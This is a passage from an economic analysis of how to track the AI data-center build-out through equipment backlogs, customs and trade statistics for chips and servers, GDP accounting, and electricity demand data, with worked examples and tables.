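Buyers are ordering earlier. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub. Such an early order gives outsiders advance notice of construction, but nobody could have been sure at the time that the turbines would serve a data center.

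The rate at which customers convert reservations into firm orders is a partial check on whether the reservations are speculative. GE Vernova's customers converted 10 GW in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). That was a little under a fifth of the reservations the company held at the start of the quarter. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations within six to 12 months on average. If conversions fell while reservations kept growing, many of the reservations would probably be speculative.

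### New equipment factories

A new factory built by an equipment maker is a stronger sign of lasting demand than a longer backlog. The maker knows more than outsiders about which orders are duplicates, and it will lose a lot of its own money if the orders disappear. The new factory also raises the capacity limit that keeps deliveries flat. Suppose orders in the worked example had stayed at 200 a quarter and a second plant had doubled capacity after two years. The backlog would have reached 1,000 by then, and the new plant would have immediately cut the wait from 30 months to 15.

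Manufacturers are expanding, but not very fast. Hitachi Energy plans a $528 million transformer factory in Mississippi that will start production in 2029, according to Kowalski's *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (2026). Investment in North American transformer capacity totals nearly $2 billion. Only one company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the core steel in the United States. GE Vernova plans to go from 20 GW of turbines a year to 30 GW in 2030, which is growth of about 11% a year. By contrast, machinery output could double within months in Binder's model of an automated economy.

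GE Vernova is expanding surprisingly slowly for a company with more than five years of orders to fill and rapidly rising prices. It appears to expect strong demand for many years, but it is not preparing for anything like an industrial explosion. Its plans could change, and a manufacturer that used AI to get more out of its existing plants might raise output before building new ones. Lead times would then fall, but they would also fall if orders collapsed. Rising deliveries would indicate higher output, since a collapse in orders would eventually reduce them.

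## Trade in AI chips, memory and servers

Servers account for most of a data center's cost, but construction statistics leave them out. Chips, memory and servers usually cross several borders before reaching a data center, and customs offices record each crossing.

South Korea's chip exports reached $63 billion in November 2026, 265% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Taiwan's total exports rose 58.9% in October to a record $96.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Higher memory prices account for part of the Korean increase, and both figures include goods other than AI hardware.

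### A server's route through customs

An AI server is built around two kinds of chip, processors and memory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced processors, mainly in Taiwan. The memory comes largely from South Korea. Soto and colleagues note that Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, computers' working memory. Memory makers ship stacks of fast memory to Taiwan, where a packaging plant mounts them beside the processor. An assembler in Taiwan, Mexico or South-East Asia then builds the finished packages into servers and ships them to the country that will run them.

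The hardware changes its customs (HS) code along the way.

| Goods | HS code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 8542.32 | Memory for phones, laptops and cars |
| Processors, including those packaged with memory | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, laptops and household appliances |
| Circuit boards and memory modules | 8473.30 | Parts for any computer |
| Servers | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers, and desktop computers shipped without a screen |
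| Complete computer systems | 8471.49 | Systems of any kind, possibly including full server racks |
| Network switches | 8517.62 | Home routers and other communications equipment |

None of these codes isolates AI hardware, because customs officers classify a chip by its function, not by what someone will run on it. A change in how companies ship their products can also move value between codes. If an American company stopped importing circuit boards and bought finished servers instead, imports under 8473.30 would fall and imports under 8471.50 would rise, with no change in computing power. Adding the codes together is therefore safer than watching one of them.

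The US government groups its roughly 22,000 trade codes into about 140 import categories by use. Computers, computer accessories and semiconductors are the three most relevant here. In July 2026, imports of computers rose by $6.9 billion from the previous month and accessories by $6.6 billion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). Imports of all goods from Mexico rose by $7 billion in the same month. Servers assembled in Mexico probably explain much of that rise, but the country total doesn't separate them from other goods.

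### Which figures come first

South Korea publishes first, and the full US report arrives about five weeks later.

| Release | Normal lag | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, first 10 days | 1 working day | About $16.6 billion of chips (November) | Total exports more than doubled on the year |
| South Korea, first 20 days | 1 working day | $38.5 billion of chips (November) | 294% on the year |
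| South Korea, full month | 1 day | $63.0 billion of chips (November) | 265% on the year |
| Taiwan, exports | 7 to 9 days | $96.8 billion (October) | 59% on the year |
| TSMC, revenue | 8 to 10 days | NT$586.9 billion (October) | 60% on the year |
| Taiwan, export orders | About 20 days | $123.8 billion (October) | 78% on the year |
| US, advance goods report | 24 to 26 days | $365.3 billion of imports (October) | 6.1% on the month |
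| US, full trade report | 34 to 36 days | $426.6 billion of imports, including services (September) | 1.2% on the month |

South Korea's customs service issues its partial export counts on the first working day after each counting period ends. The Korea Herald's *Exports more than double in 1st 10 days of Nov* (2026) reported the ten-day count on 11 November. The 20th was a Friday, so the 20-day count came out on Monday 23 November. EconoTimes' *South Korea Sets First 10-Day November Export Record as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026) put chips at 49.7% of the $33.5 billion in exports for the first ten days.

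Export counts for part of a month are noisy because one public holiday can remove a large share of the working days. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026) reports that total exports rose 101.5%, but only 95.2% per working day, because the period had half a working day more than in 2025. The 20-day count also overstated chip growth for the full month by about 30 percentage points. That error hardly matters when chip exports have more than tripled, but in an ordinary year it would hide the real change. Sources also differ on the full-month growth rate. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) gives 259% for the same dollar amount, perhaps because it uses a revised figure for 2025.

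Of these series, TSMC's revenue is the closest to the supply of AI processors. *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the company released September's sales on 8 October. October's followed on 10 November. TSMC also makes phone chips, and *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) attributes October's 14.7% rise from September partly to the new iPhone. The 43.3% rise over the first ten months of the year is a better guide to the trend.

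Taiwan's export orders cover more than its exports because they include orders that Taiwanese companies will fill from factories abroad. In July 2026, American customers placed orders worth $40.8 billion, Focus Taiwan reported, while Taiwan shipped about $23 billion of goods to the United States. Some of the difference is goods that Taiwan will ship later, but much of it is probably production in places such as Mexico. Orders also come before shipments, so they can give earlier warning even though order data is released later than export data. October's orders, published on 20 November, were up 8.4% on September.

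The advance US trade report for October came out on 27 November, according to Forbes Middle East's *US Goods Trade Deficit Widens 10.7% To $149.5B In October* (2026). It covers nearly all goods but gives only broad categories. The full report follows about ten days later and adds detail by country and product. The full report for September came out on 4 November, and IndustryWeek's *US Trade Deficit Contracts Slightly in September* (2026) attributed the rise in imports to computers and accessories.

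The delay in publishing US trade data makes them more accurate. Customs documents cover every declared shipment above a small value, so the figures contain no sampling error, and late documents are rare. The Census Bureau revised its unadjusted figure for June's goods imports by less than 0.1% a month later, whereas it has revised its construction figures by as much as 30%.

China's customs administration usually publishes headline figures within two weeks of the month's end and product tables around the 20th. It normally combines January and February, when the Lunar New Year holiday disrupts trade. The tables give both the number and the value of chips imported, but the number counts a cheap controller the same as an AI processor. Exporting countries' data on the same trade come out earlier. South Korea, for example, reported on 1 December that its exports to China had risen 154% in November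 to $30.6 billion.

### How much of the rise is price

When memory becomes scarce, South Korea can export the same number of chips for far more money. The link between value, price and quantity is

(1 + growth in value) = (1 + growth in price) × (1 + growth in quantity)

Chip exports in November were worth 3.65 times as much as a year earlier. Calculating how much export volume increased requires knowing how much prices changed.

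| If chip prices rose by | Then the volume of chips rose by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 143% |
| 100% | 82% |
| 200% | 22% |
| 265% | 0% |

The Bank of Korea's monthly export price indexes for DRAM and for semiconductors as a whole are the natural source for the first column. Soto and colleagues use them as a proxy for the cost of memory in AI systems. The bank publishes the indexes in both Korean won and dollars. An analyst working with dollar exports needs the dollar version, because in the won version a fall in the currency would look like a rise in chip prices.

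TSMC's sales suggest that higher prices account for a large part of the increase in Korean chip exports. TSMC's processors and South Korea's memory go into many of the same servers, but TSMC's revenue rose 60% in October while Korean chip exports more than tripled in November. If the volume of Korean chip exports also rose 60%, their average price rose about 130%. This estimate is rough because newer servers may need more memory per processor and TSMC's own prices may have changed.

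Taiwan's export figures also partly reflect higher prices. The finance ministry cited higher electronics prices as well as AI demand to explain record exports in May (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan exports hit record high*) and August (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand*).

The Census Bureau publishes US imports both in current dollars and with price changes removed, so changes in volume can be separated from changes in price. The figures below are for capital goods, which include computers, chips and most machinery but not cars.

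| US imports of capital goods | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, billions of dollars | 100.6 | 148.5 | +48% |
| Volume, billions of 2017 dollars | 89.9 | 117.2 | +30% |
| Implied price | | | +13% |

Dividing the value ratio (1.48) by the volume ratio (1.30) gives a price increase of about 14%, so about two-thirds of the increase in value came from volume and one-third from price. The volume figures are seasonally adjusted and the value figures are not, but comparing the same month in two years removes most of that mismatch. The price indexes try to adjust for quality, so volume is not a simple count of units, and a server that costs the same but computes faster can count as more volume.

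Imports have kept growing since July. EconoTimes' *U.S. Goods Imports Hit Record $365.3 Billion in October* (2026) reported that capital goods imports rose by $13.4 billion, or 8.5%, in October alone. This puts them at about $171 billion, 22% above July's seasonally adjusted figure.

### Growth outside electronics

Recent trade growth is concentrated in computing, whereas an industrial surge would raise trade in many kinds of equipment. US goods imports were $40.8 billion higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, before seasonal adjustment. Imports of capital goods rose by $47.9 billion, so imports of all other goods combined fell. Within capital goods, imports of generators and their accessories rose only 2% in the first seven months of the year, and imports of industrial engines rose 5%.

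The exporting countries show much the same pattern. Two technology categories made up 83% of Taiwan's exports in October, while South Korea's car exports fell 2.8% in November. Taiwan's machinery exports also rose 35.5%, to $2.9 billion, according to *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026). The finance ministry attributes that rise mainly to chipmakers buying production equipment, so it is better read as part of the compute build-out than as an early sign of an industrial surge.

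### When customs offices count the same chip twice

Adding up different countries' exports counts some components more than once. In a hypothetical example, South Korea ships $20,000 of memory to Taiwan, which ships $240,000 of packaged processors to Mexico, which ships a $300,000 server to the United States. Together, the three countries record $560,000 of exports for one $300,000 server. If the assembler moved from Mexico to Taiwan, recorded exports would fall to $320,000 for the same server.

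Re-exports, which are goods that enter a country and leave again almost unchanged, cause a simpler kind of double counting. The US export total includes them. In July 2026, the United States re-exported $4.9 billion of foreign goods to Canada, about a sixth of its exports there. A server that passed through an American warehouse on its way to Toronto would raise US imports even though no American data center had bought it. Subtracting re-exports from imports removes most of this error if an analyst can find both under the same codes.

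Adding up several countries' exports is therefore a poor way to measure the world's AI hardware. Imports by the countries that install the servers are a better measure, although they also include parts that factories build into products for export.

### Checking one country's figures against another's

Comparing one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, a method called mirror statistics, can reveal errors that neither set of figures shows alone. Taiwan and the United States are a good pair to compare because so much of their trade is computing hardware.

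In both July 2026 and October 2025, U.S. figures for imports from Taiwan were higher than Taiwan's figures for exports to the United States. Taiwan exported $18.65 billion of goods to the United States in July 2025, Hung and Chan reported for Reuters. Trading Economics' *Taiwan Exports Rise Less Than Expected* (2026) reports year-on-year growth of 25.2% for July 2026, which implies exports of about $23.3 billion. The U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) recorded $25.7 billion of imports from Taiwan that month. For October 2025, 何's figures imply exports of about $21.1 billion, while the two agencies' *October 2025 Press Highlights* (2026) lists imports of $22.3 billion.

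| Month | Taiwan's exports to the US ($ billion) | US imports from Taiwan ($ billion) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 6% |
| July 2026 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 10% |
| Change | +11% | +15% | |

Freight and insurance can't explain this gap. Many countries include them in import values, which therefore exceed the partner's export values, but the US customs value excludes both. Shipping delays are also an unlikely cause, because they should make imports lag behind exports when trade is growing.

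The gap more likely comes from different rules for assigning trade to countries. The United States records an import under the country where it was made, even if it arrived through another country. Taiwan may have recorded the same goods as exports to Hong Kong or Malaysia. If more Taiwanese hardware now reaches the United States through other countries, the gap would widen, as it did here. Two months of data are too few to establish that, but both countries' records show that trade grew by 10% to 15% over the nine months.

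Comparing two countries' trade figures doesn't always provide an independent check. The United States uses Canada's import records to measure its exports to Canada, so the two countries' figures will largely agree even if those records contain errors.

### Tariffs, new codes and smuggling

US goods imports fell 19%, from $342 billion in March 2025 to $277 billion in April, after importers rushed to bring in goods before new tariffs.

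The rush barely affected computing equipment. After adjusting for price changes, imports of consumer goods fell by a third between those two months, but capital goods fell by only 3%. Medicines were a large part of the stockpile. Americans imported $190 billion of them in the first seven months of 2025 and $100 billion in the same months of 2026.

Stockpiling in 2025 still distorts growth rates a year later. Total US goods imports rose only 1.3% between the first seven months of 2025 and the same period in 2026, largely because the 2025 figure was so high. Capital goods imports rose 36% while consumer goods imports fell sharply, so the total does not reveal the compute build-out.

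The U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis say that most mistakes in customs declarations involve missing or invalid product codes or missing quantities. These mistakes have little effect on total imports, but they can affect figures for a single product. The new edition of the HS, which takes effect in January 2028, could cause a larger break in the data. If it splits or merges computing codes, analysts will need to combine the affected codes to keep the series comparable.

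Smuggling mostly hides where chips end up. US export controls limit which AI chips companies may sell to China. A smuggler can have chips sent legally to a buyer in a third country, then move them to China undeclared or under a false description. The first shipment appears in trade data with the wrong final destination, and the second doesn't appear as AI chips.

A sharp rise in trade with a possible transit country is weak evidence of smuggling. Taiwan's exports to South-East Asia rose 84% in October, to $18.5 billion, but the region also assembles servers and builds its own data centers. A better test would compare the number of chips entering a country with the number exported in servers or installed in data centers there. If far more chips entered, the excess could reflect stockpiling, smuggling or something else.

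### Why the boom looks small in GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, which statisticians calculate mainly from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company buys $100 million of imported servers, investment and imports each rise by $100 million, so US GDP does not change. The GDP calculation subtracts imports to remove foreign production that the investment figure has already counted. The subtraction does not mean that imports harm the economy.

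Imported computing hardware counts toward a country's investment but doesn't add to its GDP. At Epoch AI's estimated cost, a gigawatt of data center capacity adds nearly $44 billion to investment. If the $30 billion of computing hardware all came from abroad, the project would add less than $14 billion to GDP, because the remaining cost includes some land, which isn't new production. Making the hardware raises GDP mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the countries that assemble the servers.

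Soto and colleagues, who are economists at the Federal Reserve, offer one way to estimate the effect on US growth. They add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtract the effect of net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. Apart from a small correction for compounding, the contribution of each category in percentage points is

contribution = 4 × (share of GDP, in percent) × (real growth in the quarter)

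Suppose computer investment is 1% of GDP and grows 10% in a quarter. It adds 4 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.4 percentage points to annualized GDP growth, where the factor of four converts quarterly growth to an annual rate. If computer imports are 0.8% of GDP and grow 12% in the same quarter, they subtract 0.38 points, so the net contribution is about 0.02 points.

The economists do not subtract all of that, because some imported computers are laptops for households and not investment. They have no direct measure of the split, so they multiply the import effect by

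*w* = capital goods imports / (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

Unadjusted customs figures give a *w* of about 0.70 for the second quarter of 2026. The imports in the example would then subtract 0.27 points, leaving a net contribution of 0.13.

This weight is the least convincing part of the method. In the first quarter of 2025 it was only 0.51, mainly because companies were stockpiling medicines and other consumer goods. With that weight, the same computer imports would have subtracted 0.20 points instead of 0.27. Servers are almost entirely investment, so *w* is also probably too low for them, and the method may overstate AI's contribution. The method also counts power facilities that serve other customers, which raises the estimate further, but it leaves out networking equipment.

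AI-related spending contributed noticeably to US growth from the start of 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, with software and computer equipment adding the most. Net of imports, however, the contribution varied widely from quarter to quarter, because sharp rises in imports offset much of the investment. Investment in computers, which BEA reports separately, is therefore a much better early indicator of the compute build-out than US GDP growth, which is a poor one.

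### Counting computing power instead of dollars

Epoch AI avoids many of these customs problems by starting with the revenue of companies that sell AI chips. In its basic calculation, it divides a company's chip revenue by an estimated price per chip to get the number of chips, then multiplies by the computing power of each. For example, if a company sold $30 billion of chips at $30,000 each, it would have sold one million chips. If its next model had the same price and was twice as fast, another $30 billion of sales would add twice as much computing power.

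The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023 but still far faster than the growth in TSMC's revenue, which rose by less than 50% in the first ten months of 2026. Both figures can be right because AI chips are a growing share of what TSMC makes and, as Soto and colleagues show, the cost of a unit of computing has fallen steeply. Dollar figures therefore understate the growth in computing power, although rising memory prices make them overstate the growth in hardware.

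Epoch AI's method also counts each chip once, however many borders it crosses. A smuggled chip still appears in the seller's revenue, so smuggling affects estimates of where the computing power is but not the world total. The main weakness is that companies rarely publish unit numbers or prices, and those that design chips for their own data centers may report no sales. The estimates also lag behind trade data. Epoch AI's October analysis used data through the middle of the year, but by October South Korea had already published three more months of chip exports.

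Neither method shows whether the chips are running. A company may buy processors before it has the electricity to run them, and a server in a warehouse counts the same in both sets of figures as one in a working data center.

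## Electricity demand and generation

Power data can help show how much of the new hardware is running, because working chips draw electricity day and night while chips in storage use none. The November edition of the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the US power sector will generate almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, a record and 2.7% more than in 2025. That growth is a real change after roughly two decades of flat demand, but it is far smaller than the near-doubling of data-center construction, and a hot summer caused part of it.

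### Hourly, monthly and annual figures

Grid operators don't read every customer's meter each hour. They work out demand from the supply side:

demand = generation + imports from neighbouring grids − exports to them

EIA publishes readings of electricity demand and generation for the United States, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, publishes them for Europe. Slower figures come from surveys of power plants and utilities.

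| Data | Breakdown | Normal lag |
|---|---|---|
| European load | Price zones, often whole countries | About an hour |
| US hourly demand | Grid areas, and zones within the largest ones | An hour or two |
| China's monthly generation | Type of power plant | About two weeks |
| China's monthly consumption | Farming, industry, services, households | Two to four weeks |
| US monthly generation and sales | States, fuels, classes of customer | About eight weeks |
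| US annual utility survey | Individual utilities, classes of customer | Nine to ten months |

Hourly electricity data are published the fastest but are the hardest to interpret. They initially contain gaps and obvious errors, which EIA corrects later, and no official hourly series separates data centers from other customers. An extra gigawatt of afternoon demand could come from a new data center, a heatwave or clouds reducing rooftop solar output.

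The monthly US sales figures are slower but more informative. Utilities usually class data centers as commercial customers, along with shops, offices and hospitals, and factories as industrial customers, so these figures are the closest that official electricity data come to separating the compute build-out from an industrial surge. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports EIA's October forecasts that commercial consumption will grow 3.7% in 2026, up from 2.9% in 2025, and industrial consumption will grow 1.2%, up from 0.7%. An industrial surge should raise the industrial figure, which has hardly moved. EIA expects industrial consumption to grow 2.7% in 2027, which would be a noticeable change, although new chip factories and oilfield equipment could explain some of it.

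China's electricity data come out sooner and cover the country with the most factories. The International Energy Agency expects Chinese electricity demand to grow 5.5% in 2026, after 5.2% in 2025. Its *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) attributes the growth to manufacturing and electric-car charging. Economists have long used Chinese electricity data as a rough check on GDP, but the monthly generation figure omits small producers, including most rooftop solar, and combines January with February.

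### The missing count of data centers

On 27 November 2026, EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects about 1,400 responses and acknowledges that no existing source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use. The first survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026, so national totals could be more than a year away. EIA would publish only aggregate data, and it does not specify in its notice whether companies must reply.

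Companies have resisted such surveys before. In 2024 EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency mines, but stopped after two mining companies sued, Kearney reported for Reuters. The agency has been more cautious this time, starting voluntary pilot studies in March 2026 in Texas, Washington state and the area around northern Virginia. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers there and asked each to report on at least one of them. That is enough to test a questionnaire but not to estimate a regional total.

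### Removing the effect of weather

Weather can change a country's annual growth in electricity demand. India's demand grew only 1.6% in 2025, when the monsoon came early and people needed less cooling, and the IEA expects 7% growth in 2026. Growth averages about 4.3% a year over the two years, though the jump between them could be mistaken for an industrial surge.

Analysts correct for weather with degree days, which measure how far a day's average temperature is from a comfortable one. The usual US base is 65°F (18°C). A day that averages 75°F counts as 10 cooling degree days, and a day that averages 50°F counts as 15 heating degree days. The analyst averages temperatures across the region, giving more weight to places where more people live, and converts them to degree days. The next step is to fit an equation to several years of past data:

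demand = base + *b* × cooling degree days + *c* × heating degree days + calendar effects + trend

Calendar effects allow for weekends and holidays. The trend term keeps ordinary growth from distorting *b* and *c*, which measure how much electricity each degree day adds. The analyst then estimates what demand would have been in normal weather:

corrected demand = actual demand − *b* × (cooling degree days − normal) − *c* × (heating degree days − normal)

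Here is an invented region in two successive Julys. Each cooling degree day adds 5 GWh, and nobody needs heating.

| | July, year 1 | July, year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual demand (GWh) | 8,400 | 9,000 | +7.1% |
| Cooling degree days (normal is 320) | 300 | 360 | |
| Correction (GWh) | +100 | −200 | |
| Corrected demand (GWh) | 8,500 | 8,800 | +3.5% |

Heat accounted for half of the apparent growth, but this estimate depends on *b*. If each degree day adds 4 GWh, corrected growth is 4.2%, and if it adds 6 GWh, corrected growth is 2.8%. The true value of *b* also changes as people buy air conditioners and heat pumps, so an equation that fitted well five years ago may now correct too little.

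The correction is still worth making. If it halves the noise in monthly demand from 2% to 1%, the time needed to detect a rise in annual growth from 2% to 4% falls from 26 months to 17, by the formula given earlier. Another approach is to look only at mild spring and autumn nights, when the data need hardly any correction because people use little heating or cooling.

Higher electricity prices are also an unreliable sign of scarcity. The October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that US wholesale electricity will cost 11% more in 2026 than in 2025, but EIA attributes the increase mainly to extreme weather, including a winter storm and the hot summer.

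### How data centers change the shape of demand

Most uses of electricity decline at night, when shops close and people sleep, but data centers keep running. Suppose a region's demand ranges from 8 GW before dawn to 16 GW on a hot afternoon. Data centers that draw a steady 2 GW would raise the minimum by 25% and the peak by 12.5%, while new air conditioners would mostly raise the peak. If an analyst finds that demand at 4 a.m. and demand at the afternoon peak have risen by the same number of gigawatts, a constant load is the likely cause.

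Virginia is the best place to look for the effect of data centers on electricity demand. In *Powering Intelligence*, a study from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Blanford, Wilson and colleagues report that it is the only state where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity. They expect that share to reach 39% to 57% by 2030. Hourly data are available for the Dominion zone of the PJM grid, which includes northern Virginia, and for eight zones in Texas. Data centers make up a larger share of demand at night than over the year as a whole. If they draw a steady 3 GW in an area where demand averages 12 GW and falls to 8 GW at night, they account for 25% of average demand and 38% of the minimum.

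The night-time minimum can also rise for reasons other than data centers. Oilfield pumps in West Texas and chip factories run around the clock. Many drivers charge electric cars overnight, and worldwide electricity use by those cars rose 38% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Automated factories would probably run all night too, so an analyst would need separate figures for commercial and industrial electricity sales to tell them from data centers.

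Data-center demand varies somewhat. Cooling systems use more electricity on hot days, and operators may cut their use when power is expensive. Texas cryptocurrency mines often switch off at such times, so peak-demand figures alone could miss part of their load.

### Electricity generated on site

Hourly demand figures count only electricity that passes through the grid. If a data center uses 1 GW and generates 0.7 GW on site, it adds 0.3 GW to measured demand. A site with no grid connection adds nothing. A third of planned US data centers would use behind-the-meter power, mostly from gas, according to a study by the research firm Cleanview reported in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. If developers carry out those plans, grid data will increasingly understate the compute build-out.

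EIA's surveys of power plants can fill part of the gap, because they also cover plants of 1 MW or more that factories, campuses and other customers own, except at sites with no grid connection. The November outlook forecasts total US generation of 4,539 TWh in 2026, about 150 TWh more than the power sector's output. Nearly all of that difference comes from customers' own plants. The difference was also about 150 TWh in 2025, so the forecast shows no growth in on-site generation. Perhaps few of the planned sites are running yet, or EIA assumes that this small category stays constant. State air-quality permits for gas turbines and pipeline companies' records of gas deliveries offer a separate check.

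### How many sites it takes to move the national figure

A data center that uses 1 GW at full load and runs at 80% of that on average consumes

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 7.0 TWh a year

Americans used 4,195 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). EIA's October forecast of 2.2% growth implies about 4,290 TWh in 2026, so the site would use 0.16% of the total. Raising national growth by one percentage point would take about 43 TWh, or six such sites running for the full year. A site that opens in July adds only half as much to that year's figure. Keeping growth a point higher would take another six sites every year.

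The assumption of 80% may be too high, especially for a site described by the size of its grid connection. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, because they keep a margin for breakdowns and maintenance. At that rate, a 1 GW connection would supply 4.4 TWh a year, and ten sites would add a percentage point. In an earlier presentation, Smith warned that the gigawatts companies quote do not convert reliably into peak demand or annual consumption.

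The electricity robots use would take even longer to notice. At Binder's figure of one kilowatt each, about five million robots running nonstop would raise US demand by 1 percent. Demand from the plants that made their steel and parts would probably show up in the data first.

The same project shows up much sooner in regional data. A 7 TWh site adds 5% to demand in an area that uses 140 TWh a year, roughly as much as Virginia. That is about 30 times the percentage it adds to the national total. Local weather makes regional data noisier, but by less than a factor of 30. Regional prices also vary more than the national average. EIA expects wholesale prices in 2026 to rise 41% in PJM's territory and fall 23% at the main trading hub in the Northwest.

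A regional jump can mislead because a company may have moved a project from one state to another. National figures respond more slowly, but such moves don't affect them.

### How much electricity data centers use

Without a survey, researchers have to model consumption. Smith and colleagues, who work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, start from shipments of servers and AI chips. They estimate how many are in use and how much power each draws, add storage and networking equipment, and allow for cooling and other overheads:

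electricity = computing equipment in use × average power × hours × overhead factor

For example, 100,000 servers that draw 6 kW each, with an overhead factor of 1.3, need 0.78 GW, or 6.8 TWh a year.

The estimates below come from Smith and colleagues' report, except for the Energy Institute's figure, which Canary Media reported.

| Estimate of US data-center use | Year | TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | 192 |
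| Energy Institute | 2025 | almost 313 |
| IEA, published in early 2025 | 2030 | about 430 |
| EPRI, published in 2026 | 2030 | about 390 to 800 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2030 | 649 (range 521 to 843) |

Even estimates of recent data center electricity use disagree. Smith and colleagues expect use to grow from 192 TWh to 464 TWh in 2028, which implies about 240 TWh in 2025 if growth is steady. The Energy Institute's figure for 2025 is over 70 TWh higher, a gap slightly larger than the increase in total US demand that EIA forecasts for 2027. Different definitions of a data center may explain part of the gap, since Smith and colleagues exclude cryptocurrency mining, for example.

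Much of the uncertainty comes from how heavily the chips are used. Smith and colleagues' main scenario assumes that AI servers answering users' requests will run at 20% of their computing capability in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both numbers to 30% increases total data-center consumption by 21%. The effect is large because, if power rises linearly from idle to full load, a server's average draw increases from 36% to 51% of its rated power with no new hardware.

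The number of chips is uncertain too. Analysts cut their forecasts of 2030 shipments by as much as half from one set to the next, as chips became more expensive and more powerful. Smith and colleagues also assume that every custom AI chip, such as those Google designs for its own use, goes to a US data center. Google runs some of its chips abroad, but nobody publishes the split.

Data centers' projected share of electricity also depends on the forecast for total consumption. Smith and colleagues put data centers at 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and 11.8%, or 649 TWh, in 2030. The 2030 share relies on a North American Electric Reliability Corporation forecast that total US consumption will grow roughly 5% a year, to about 5,500 TWh. If the total grew only 2% a year, 649 TWh would be about 14% of it. EIA's long-run projections are far lower. Data centers could account for 33% of commercial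 buildings' electricity by 2050, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Commercial customers now use a little over a third of US electricity. If that held, data centers would use around 12% of the total in 2050, the share Smith and colleagues expect in 2030.

### What the forecasters expect

EIA has substantially revised its near-term forecasts. The July growth rates are calculated from totals Reuters reported, and the earliest figure comes from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025).

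| Date of EIA forecast | US growth in 2026 | US growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (sales to customers) | 2.6% | — |
| July 2026 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| October 2026 | 2.2% | 1.6% |

EIA nearly halved its forecast for 2027 electricity demand growth in three months. It cut expected total demand for the year by about 43 TWh, as much as six large data centers use in a year. The pause on new connections in Texas that began in August may account for some of the cut. In its November outlook, EIA also expects a milder summer to reduce household demand in 2027, so growth could slow even if data centers open on schedule.

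In a scenario built on its February 2026 outlook, EIA also modeled faster growth in electricity demand, raising growth rates by half in regions with many data centers and by one percentage point elsewhere. The scenario tests how the grid would cope with a bigger compute build-out, and the growth it assumes is well short of an industrial surge.

The IEA expects US demand to grow by nearly 2% a year to 2030, with data centers responsible for about half of the increase, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers would therefore add about one percentage point a year. Smith and colleagues' path adds an average of 76 TWh a year, or about 1.8 points. Over three years, the difference would be more than 2% of US consumption and about 7% of commercial sales. Ordinary sales data should start to show which projection is more accurate before the end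 of the decade, even if EIA's new survey has problems.

Data centers account for a small share of world electricity demand. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the IEA forecasts that world consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, growing 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. Data-center consumption rose 17% in 2025, Bloomberg reported, but industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more to the increase in demand. The IEA projects that data centers will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total if overall growth continues at its recent pace.

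### Could output surge without much more electricity?

Electricity data would be a poor warning sign if AI could raise output without using much more power. This is already happening with AI's own output, which has grown much faster than computing capacity. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that each year, a dollar spent on running AI models bought about 16 times as much output as the year before. They derive computing capacity partly from projections of electricity use, so their figures aren't independent evidence of how much power AI needs. Still, slow growth in electricity demand is weak evidence against rapid progress in AI.

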